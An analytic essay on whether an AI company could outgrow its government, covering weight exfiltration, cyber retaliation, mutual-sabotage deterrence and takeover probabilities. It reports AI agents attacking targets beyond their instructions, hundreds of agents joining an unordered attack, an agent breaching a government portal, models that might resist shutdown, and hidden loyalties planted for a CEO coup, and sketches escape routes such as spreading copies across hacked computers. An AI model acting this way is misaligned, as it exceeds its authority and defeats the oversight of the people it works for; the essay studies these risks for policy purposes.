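The Pentagon is better protected, because its copies of Claude run on its own or its cloud suppliers' systems, where Anthropic cannot reach them. A lab could still refuse to provide newer models, and the old ones would gradually fall behind. It could also train a model in advance to resist some requests, which the appeals court thought the Pentagon reasonably feared. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2025, when it used the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused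 some requests. Anthropic fixed the problem when it heard about it, but a hostile lab would not, and officials might have trouble telling a safety refusal from sabotage.

A government's best defense against an AI lab that refuses its demands is to have several suppliers. If one lab were years ahead, as Cotra fears, officials would have no comparable supplier to turn to, and the lab could refuse almost anything.

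### Weights and hacking

A lab that expected the government to seize it by force could move its model weights out of the government's reach. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can send that in about 13 minutes, faster than any police force could react. But whoever received the file would still need a very large number of chips to use it, and American export rules apply in most places that have enough.

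A lab that destroyed its weights to keep them from the state would lose its most valuable asset and its means of defense. The state might still get a copy, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run labs' commercial models on their own machines, and the government could order them to keep those copies. An unreleased model has fewer copies, so a threat to delete it is more credible. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, and every engineer asked to delete the weights would know that the company would not survive it.

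Cyber retaliation is the most frightening possibility, because a lab can have a cyberweapon long before it has a factory. On September 1 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI promised to restrict the model's full abilities to a small group of testers, but a company's own staff do not face these limits.

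Other evidence suggests that such a weapon would be hard to control, so a chief executive who planned a limited strike as a warning could not be sure it would stay limited. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted about 700 agents that joined the July attack on Hugging Face without being told to.

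A lab might threaten to shut down hospitals or the power grid unless soldiers withdrew. Nobody has tested Astra against a defended military network, so its strength against the targets that matter most is unknown. An attack on the grid would also hurt the lab, which runs on the same electricity. Threatening either target would also remove legal and political doubts about using force, even among officials who had hesitated over an antitrust case.

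The attackers also need machines. If the agents ran in the lab's own data centers, cutting the electricity would stop them once the backup fuel ran out, or sooner if soldiers reached the generators. If the lab had spread copies across thousands of hacked computers, a power cut would not be enough, and officials would need strong AI of their own to find the copies, which they could get only if a rival lab was close behind.

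### Arrests, frozen accounts and whether employees would obey

Yukos shows how a government can break a rich company that has no weapons. It was one of Russia's largest oil companies, and its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in the country. Police arrested him in October 2003. The government then demanded billions of dollars in back taxes, froze assets, and auctioned the company's main oil fields 14 months after the arrest. In 2014, years after Yukos had ceased to exist, an international tribunal awarded its former majority shareholders about $50 billion.

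Federal agents can arrest an executive in public without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe he committed a serious crime. Officials usually need a judge's approval to freeze a domestic company's accounts, but a judge can give it in secret and within hours. Anthropic's $237 billion is in banks and securities that US courts can reach. Without that money, the company could not pay its staff or the firms that rent it chips. Arresting executives might matter less in a lab where AI did most of the work, since the AI agents would keep following their last instructions.

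For now, a firm needs people to resist seizure, and AI employees have sometimes defied authority. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within five days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Staff from OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, although their companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

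These cases suggest that staff would support a lab that refused to build something they thought immoral, but not that they would help a chief executive fight the police. None of these employees risked prison, and all could have found another job. Employees who back a lab's refusal to help with surveillance are likely to be the first to report it for planning a cyberattack. Soldiers and other government staff could also refuse to carry out a seizure if they doubted it was legal, but a court order would settle most of those doubts.

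If a lab trained its AI agents to follow its leaders, they would keep working after the human employees had left. But agents trained to obey the law, as Cotra proposes, should refuse an unlawful order to attack. If the agents were unreliable, the lab could not count on them to do either. How a lab trains its internal models therefore matters as much to the state as how many guards the lab has.

### Days against months

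The state's tools take effect in days, while most of the firm's take months, so the firm can do little that lasts before the government acts unless it has prepared beforehand.

| Step | Who takes it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a one-terabyte model over a fast line | Firm | 13 minutes |
| Seizing the steel mills, 1952 | State | Hours |
| From Hegseth's ultimatum to Trump's ban | State | 3 days |
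| Anthropic's first injunction | Firm | 17 days |
| Winning back the steel mills | Firm | 55 days |
| Converting a car plant to make robots | Firm | 6 to 10 months |
| The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude | State | 7 months |

The last row is the exception for the state. Officials can give up a supplier only as fast as they can replace its product, and replacement takes longer as they use AI for more of their work. A government that runs its air defenses and its payroll on one company's models would put both at risk by seizing that company in three days.

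Most of a government's delay comes before it acts. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued for months before the ultimatum, and officials could safely take that long because Claude was not becoming much more powerful during the dispute. If a lab's research ran at ten times its normal speed, the lab would make more than three years of ordinary progress during four months of argument.

If officials act against a lab while it is still weak, they will have little evidence that it is dangerous, and a judge may find, as Lin did, that they are punishing a critic. If they wait until the evidence is overwhelming, the courts will support them, but by then the lab may be able to resist physically.

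Officials could narrow this gap by preparing before any dispute. Congress could write a seizure law that requires a judge's review within days and sets a clear standard of evidence, so that a president would not have to stretch laws from 1948 and 1950. Agencies could keep tested copies of several companies' models on their own machines. The Pentagon already had copies of Claude Gov installed this way, and they would have kept running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw them.

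## The mutual-sabotage proposal and what foreign governments could do

If a government moved against its own lab too late, other governments might still stop the lab, and they would have reason to try because a company that could ignore Washington could probably ignore Beijing and Brussels too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the best-known argument that rival powers would block a bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to labs.

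*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no major power would wait while a rival turned a lead in AI into total dominance. A threatened power would sabotage the rival's project first, and because every power expects this, none would gain by racing. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

### How the threat is supposed to work

A worried state would escalate in steps, beginning with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), these steps give the other side chances to back down and let the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

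The proposal's name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which a state that launches nuclear weapons expects to be destroyed in return. But states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence would hold for some years, until states could verify what the others were building.

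The threat works only under three conditions:

- Rivals must detect a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks suggests treating thousands of AIs doing AI research without people as the line no state may cross.
- Data centers must stay vulnerable. Today they cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not to fortify them heavily.
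- The threat must be credible, so the attacker needs both the means and the nerve to carry it out.

### What the critics doubt

Critics have attacked all three conditions. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies would watch chips and buildings and miss better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less hardware than its American rivals. Spies would also have many targets to watch, since at least a dozen American labs are developing advanced models. A state that missed a breakthrough could lose its independence, and a false alarm could start a war.

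MIRI adds that progress toward automated research is gradual, so a lab can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Claude's share of Anthropic's research, for example, rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and it is hard to say when China should have acted. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because a state is supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage but needs inspections to know when to make the threat.

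Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that the line need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining one, and no rival has tested them. This reply answers the complaint about vagueness better than the one about spying, since even METR, working from Anthropic's internal records, could give only a wide range for the company's speedup.

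MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. A lab can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 percent of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept going at a slower pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence could slow AI but not halt it for good, and warns that if labs became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile threats would be the only deterrent left.

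*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, focuses on whether threats to sabotage AI projects are credible. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and a retaliatory strike is nearly certain to do terrible damage. An attack on an AI project might fail, and it might also bring retaliation, since American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders could decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

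*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), is an early critique of the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is attacked, so it may as well carry on. They reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because fortifying a project uses up resources and slows it.

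Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. But they want early, mild attacks to show a rival which line it has crossed, and an anonymous attack does that poorly, because a lab whose cooling fails for no apparent reason may simply repair it.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, assigned probabilities to the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did that, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but he reviewed the whole debate and is fairly sympathetic to the logic.

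Some RAND researchers would rather make countries less vulnerable to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds a call for mutual restraint. If this resilience came from fortifying data centers, however, it would also protect a lab from its own government.

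### When the target is a company

Most of this debate treats the United States as a single decision-maker. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, but expects Washington to take more control if China attacks.

A threat works only if its target can comply. China would normally threaten Washington and expect it to restrain the lab. If the lab had already outgrown its government, Washington could promise to stop it and fail, so China would have to threaten the lab directly or attack it.

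A company is in one respect an easier target than a state. A state that lost its AI project would still have taxes, territory and an army, while a lab that lost its data centers would have little power left. MIRI's objection that sabotage only causes delay is also weaker for a private lab, because its lead is short. In the earlier example of a lab moving at ten times normal speed, the leader is thirty months of ordinary progress ahead on April 1. If sabotage stopped its work that day, the rival would catch up on July 1, provided the attackers left the rival alone.

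Stealing a model's weights might achieve as much as sabotage with less risk of war. One reply to Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls this arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. But it would narrow the gap between the thief and the firm, and the firm would keep its model. If a foreign government stole the model and shared it with nobody, the firm's own government would be no better off.

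The main difficulty is timing. The American military protects a data center in Memphis whether or not the government likes its owner, so a foreign power that attacks it before the firm breaks with Washington risks war with the United States. After the break, Washington might tolerate an attack or even ask for one, but by then the firm would be at its strongest.

Foreign sabotage could also push Washington toward or away from intervening in AI labs. MIRI suggests that governments may let private firms race ahead because they fear that any intervention would spoil their chance of winning, and an attack from abroad could strengthen that fear. Or the government might take over the labs to protect them, which would end a private firm's bid for independence even if the sabotage did little damage.

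### What foreign governments did in 2026

The measures governments took openly in 2026 were much milder. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

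A fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. At October's pace of sales, the same percentage would be about $2.4 billion, or 1 percent of the company's cash after its share sale. So far the Commission's role seems to have produced information, such as OpenAI's report on the German wiki, more than penalties.

These powers depend mostly on what a company sells in Europe. The act's preamble excludes models that a company uses only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Even if the Commission showed that the act covered such a model, the strongest order it could give would be to withdraw the model from Europe. A lab that already planned to stop selling its best AI would lose little, and it could use the chips that had served European customers for research.

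Australia learned only in September that its Medicare portal had been breached in June, and its government responded with an inquiry into OpenAI. An inquiry can publish documents and question people in Australia, but OpenAI's engineers, logs and data centers are mostly elsewhere, so it relies heavily on the company's cooperation. The government could put more pressure on OpenAI by ending its own purchases or restricting the company's sales, but it still could not inspect the internal model that got into the portal. The inquiry may matter more for the information it gives officials in Washington, who have the legal authority to act on it.

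The United States and China are the two governments best placed to stop a runaway lab, and in September they agreed to a new series of talks on AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the talks would be regular and that the two sides would set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) carried the White House's description of the same agreement, which called the subject "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term.

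The United States and China left the details for their November dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists harder questions. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report.

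The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel at a summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the dialogue was set for November 27. Neither government seems to have announced a definition of an incident or a reporting deadline by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

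Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the channel to work, both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home. If the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's portal had entered a Chinese system instead, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion.

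The channel is for accidents and attacks, so it does not cover a lab whose research is quietly accelerating. The channel could still help in the worst case. If agents belonging to a breakaway firm attacked a Chinese power station, Beijing would need to know within hours whether Washington had ordered the attack. American officials could also use the channel to ask China not to shelter the firm.

| Measure | Effect on a firm's sales | Effect on AI it uses only in-house |
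|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers | Can end them in Europe | Some information, but no clear power to stop it |
| Australian inquiry | Could cost it government contracts | None directly |
| US–China incident channel | None | None, unless something goes wrong |
| Withholding chipmaking equipment or memory | None at first | Slows expansion over years |
| Stealing the weights | Gives it a new competitor | Ends its lead over the thief, but not its use of the model |
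| Sabotaging its data centers | Interrupts them | Slows or stops it, at the risk of war with the host state |

The public measures from 2026 thus limit sales. Measures that could stop a lab from using a model internally are either slow, like cutting off equipment, or illegal.

### A foreign state that takes the firm's side

Some foreign governments might help a firm in conflict with its own government. Forethought recommends that any government-led AI project offer outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their independence, so that they have less reason to steal the model weights or attack the project. A private firm could make the same kind of offer, perhaps giving a dozen governments cheap access to its best AI if they stayed out of its fight with Washington. They would have to trust the promises of a company that was defying its own government, but each might prefer a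 share of the technology to a confrontation.

A state with a weak AI industry would gain the most from taking a lab in. Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as an example of a country that might start a war if it lost hope of sabotaging or copying its rivals' AI, and Russia could get much the same thing from a lab that defected. It also has experience sheltering people wanted by the US, such as Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor who leaked classified files and has lived in Russia since 2013. A few engineers could bring a model's weights with them as easily as he carried documents.

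But a lab needs far more than a safe location, and American export rules would make it difficult to bring or buy the chips it needs. Russia has gas and nuclear weapons but few advanced chips. China could offer electricity, an army and its own chips, though they are not as good as Nvidia's, and it would demand the most in return. Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms must assist their government whenever it asks.

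The firm's bargaining power would fall once it moved to a new host country. The host would control the buildings, the electricity and the police, and could copy the model weights. At first the host would still need the firm's researchers. But if the AI had taken over most of the research, the host would need few of them, and the founders would have little left to bargain with.

Arming a firm that stayed in the United States would be riskier still. States that arm rebels usually do it where the government cannot police its own borders, and shipping explosives to a company in Texas could start a war. A foreign government could more easily supply money, stolen information about the US government's plans, or computing capacity abroad, and more easily deny having done so. A rival power might offer this help only to distract Washington.

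A foreign government would have to weigh the benefits of helping the firm against what the firm could do next. It can safely help a company that it can control, but then the company has only exchanged one host state for another. If the firm's AI were strong enough to hold off the US government, any state that helped the firm would have good reason to fear that the firm could overpower it too.

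## Where the conditions conflict with each other

A firm could meet all seven conditions at different times and still not outgrow its host state, because most of them have to hold at the same time. Several of them conflict. For example, a lab that keeps its best model secret gives up the revenue from selling it. But very fast progress in software would make nearly all the conditions easier to meet at once, so the chance that they all hold depends heavily on whether this effect is stronger than the conflicts.

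### Secrecy and money

A lab has to sell a model to earn money from it, but selling it lets rivals learn from it. Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as "inherent to remaining at the frontier," according to Common Dreams. Even an announcement can help rivals. Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that OpenAI made models like its o1 much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how o1's performance improved as it used more computing to answer.

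A firm might need to hide its work only briefly, or hide only a small part of it. Anthropic has enough cash to fund about two years of research without customers. A small group could also misuse a lab's AI while the lab went on selling it. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview published by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson imagined executives diverting 1 percent of a project's computing capacity to superintelligent systems and asking them how to seize power. Customers would hardly notice. But 1 percent would be enough only for plans and perhaps hacking, not for factories.

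A firm with no competitors could sell its AI's labor at a monopoly price. Davidson suggested that it might keep 90 percent of the value its customers gained, spend the money on machines and raw materials, and end up with a double-digit share of world output. A tenth of world output is about $10 trillion a year, nearly twice what the US Treasury collects. But a second seller would bring the price down, and Claude Mythos Preview had a close rival within weeks. That case suggests that a lab can hold back a model for a few months, but that this does not stop others from building their own.

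Selling shares to the public creates a milder version of the same conflict, because listed firms must disclose information about their business. But a listed firm can still keep its unreleased models secret, and Anthropic's private fundraising shows that a firm could finance a software surge without listing. If it later needed public investors to pay for factories, the factories would be visible anyway.

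### Hidden software and visible factories

Satellites can miss a surge in software, but factories need land, power, suppliers and, at first, construction workers, so outsiders could watch a robot factory being built just as they watched Colossus 2.

The firm might only have to hide what the factories were for, as in the coup story by Davidson and his co-authors. But officials can stop a site even if they misunderstand its purpose. The governor of Texas, for example, held up data centers without suspecting a plot.

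The firm would also have to finish building before its lead ran out, which is unlikely if its physical capital takes about a year to double, as Davidson first expected.

Davidson described one way to make a lead last longer. Spending on AI development roughly triples every year, he said, while the world makes less than $1 trillion worth of computer chips a year. If the next step in AI cost $1 trillion, only one company could take it. OpenAI's compute budget of roughly $50 billion for 2026 would pass $1 trillion in 2029 if it tripled every year. Chip production will grow too, which would leave more room for rivals. Buying most of the world's AI chips would also end a company's secrecy even as it extended its lead, because the chipmakers, its competitors and the officials who license exports would find out.

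A firm could try to meet the two conditions one after the other, by hiding while its software improved and then building as fast as possible. But construction would take months, during which officials could see the buildings and the firm could not yet defend them, and a government can act within days. To survive that period, the firm would need either a weapon that does not come from a factory, such as hacking, or a government unwilling to act.

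### A state that depends on the firm

In Davidson's essay, the company protects its monopoly partly by making the government rely too heavily on its services. In the interview, he added that it could tell a head of state that the nation's economic and geopolitical strength depended on it, and threaten to move abroad. But each agency that adopts the company's AI gives officials another reason to want control of it. The company's threat is strongest against agencies that use a model on the company's servers, because it could not switch off copies installed on government servers, as the Pentagon's were.

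Governments could also come to depend on AI companies for taxes. 80,000 Hours warns that a government that got most of its revenue from them would lose a self-interested reason to look after its citizens, and would mostly cater to the companies. That would make officials less willing to hurt a firm, but they might be just as willing to take it over, since a state that owned the firm would collect all its profits instead of a share.

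Automation also makes a firm more rewarding for a state to seize. Engineers may quit if a government takes over their company, but if AI agents do the work, officials who hold the weights and the data centers have the workforce too, unless someone has trained the agents to refuse them.

### Fewer people and untested AI

A firm that planned to defy its government would gain from replacing its staff with AI, since this would remove the people most likely to object or talk to the police. Davidson expects the big change to come only when AI can replace people completely, because a leader whose staff merely use AI still needs their help.

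However, its leader would then rely on AI whose loyalty he could not confirm. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario that depends on two assumptions. Developers must be able to give AI the goals they intend, and an AI's goals must be hard for anyone to check, or somebody would discover the plot. The authors acknowledge that these assumptions are in tension, because developers who cannot check an AI's goals can hardly be sure they set them correctly. They add that a takeover by a CEO with loyal AI would look the same from outside as one in which the AI was using the CEO and would later turn on him. They hope this uncertainty will deter people from attempting a takeover.

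Davidson thinks a hidden loyalty is much more likely to come from deliberate engineering than from an accident of training, so a CEO who ordered one would have some reason to trust it. But in 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, and Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown," according to Common Dreams. A cautious CEO could have a few trusted people watch the AI, but any of them might reveal the secret.

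Allies inside the firm would also have reason to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. Davidson's essay describes a case where 51 of 100 equally wealthy people join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so people might refuse to join the 51 in the first place. One of his answers is that a country's government could stop any group from breaking away.

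Anthropic's founders can outvote its chief executive only because courts would enforce the company's rules. A firm that had escaped its government's control would lose that safeguard. Whoever the AI obeyed would then control the firm, so the other founders would have good reason to object beforehand.

### Landlords who can refuse

Renting chips lets a lab grow quickly without building anything, but the owners would probably obey a court order to cut the lab off. Owning the chips would solve this problem but would require large, visible buildings. Anthropic, which had the top-ranked model in December 2026, rents nearly all of its chips. Google comes closest to having both a leading model and its own chips, but officials could put pressure on its advertising business as well as its AI.

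### Conditions that can replace each other

A firm may not need all seven conditions. If its lead were large enough, it would not need secrecy, because officials could not stop it even if they knew everything. The lead would have to be in abilities that matter in a confrontation. AI that was years ahead at research but no better than the state's own AI at hacking or weapons design would not prevent the state from cutting off the firm's electricity.

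If the government chose not to act, the firm would need neither secrecy nor a large lead. In *AI 2027*, officials know what the leading company has and help it get more chips.

80,000 Hours tells another such story, about an invented company called Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Rivals follow within months, and the government puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex 60 percent of the compute behind American AI, the council's economic models predict economic collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped, so Apex prevails without a secret laboratory or an army.

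Apex has not outgrown its state, because nobody gives it orders and so it has none to refuse. But a government this permissive would let a firm build up its power openly until it could refuse an order.

A firm could not count on that permission lasting, since voters can replace the officials who gave it, as they did in Texas in November. A serious accident could also end it. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 percent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. If the experts are right, a firm that avoided accidents might keep its freedom for years.

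The firm needs some kind of lead over other labs. If two or three labs have equally good AI, the state can switch suppliers and use one lab's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's.

### How the chances combine

The seven conditions fit into five groups: a lead that AI research widens, officials who do not act in time, enough resources, physical power, and the ability to withstand seizure and outside interference. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

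| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 40% chance, independent of the others | 0.4⁵ | 1% |
| The lead has a 40% chance, and each of the rest has an 80% chance once it holds | 0.4 × 0.8⁴ | 16% |
| The same, but a conflict cuts one of the rest to 20% | 0.4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 | 4% |
| The same, but conflicts cut two of the rest to 20% | 0.4 × 0.8² × 0.2² | 1% |

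The first two rows can reflect the same overall probability for each condition. If each of the last four conditions has an 80 percent chance when the firm has the lead and about a 13 percent chance when it does not, its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.13, or about 40 percent, as in the first row. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each condition is and still differ by a factor of sixteen on the probability of the outcome, because only one of them thinks the conditions tend to occur together.

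A fast software explosion would bring the conditions together because the same AI could help with all of them by earning money, designing robots, replacing staff, drafting legal challenges and finding weaknesses in government computers. Forethought similarly argues that a CEO with exclusive access to advanced AI could prepare a coup by using its research and hacking skills to plant loyalties that others would not detect. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that checks and balances built up over centuries at human speed might not work at AI speed.

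Several things could weaken the link. A shortage of chips for experiments might slow research, or AI might get much better at programming without getting much better at running factories. Close rivals would have similar tools, so the leader's AI would give it less of an advantage in meeting each of the other conditions. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* also considers a CEO takeover less likely if making AI safe requires a government-led slowdown, because officials would then be watching what happens inside the companies. An explosion might even work against the firm if it alarmed officials, rivals and foreign governments at once.

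Governments could also weaken the link on purpose by keeping several suppliers and planning how they would take over a lab. 80,000 Hours cautions that stronger oversight of AI companies could make it easier for government officials to seize power themselves. A measure that makes a corporate takeover less likely may therefore leave the total risk of a takeover about the same.

### Published estimates

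None of the best-known estimates measures exactly the chance that a firm will outgrow its host state. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, comes closest to estimating who will have the lead. IAPS asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy who would build the first AIR-10, its workshop's label for a very advanced AI system.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
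|---|---|---|
| *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* | 2% to 20% | A CEO uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over |
| Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution | About 10% over 30 years | Anyone, including a president, carries out an AI-enabled coup in the United States |
| Davidson, for Forethought | "Plausible" but "unlikely" | One company outgrows the rest of the world economically |
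| IAPS | 34% | A project led by the US government builds the first AIR-10, assuming it first appears in the United States by 2035 |
| Brandt and Segal | 75% of experts | Companies and other nonstate actors gain leverage over the state by 2035 |

The range of 2 to 20 percent comes from several members of one team, who differ tenfold even though they have thought about the same scenarios. Their estimates assume that AI itself does not take over. If an AI takeover had a 30 percent chance, the overall range would fall to between 1.4 and 14 percent. The estimates include cases where a CEO rules from behind a friendly president, as in the team's story, which do not count as outgrowing the state. They exclude takeovers by a group of executives, and the team says including these would raise the probability.

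Davidson puts the risk of a coup at about 10 percent, and would put it at about 2 percent without AI, so AI accounts for about eight percentage points. He did not say how much of that comes from companies. In the interview he named both companies and the executive branch as the main threats, so the risk from companies alone must be below 10 percent.

On the same assumption, the IAPS figure leaves a 66 percent chance that a private project builds the first AIR-10. That is only a step toward outgrowing the state, because the government could still take over the project. The experts surveyed by Brandt and Segal were asked about a much weaker outcome, since a company can gain leverage by lobbying well. The 75 percent is the share of experts who expected this outcome, not the probability that it will happen.

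Davidson gave no figure for the next five years. He said he sees risk in that period only because AI research might cause an intelligence explosion.
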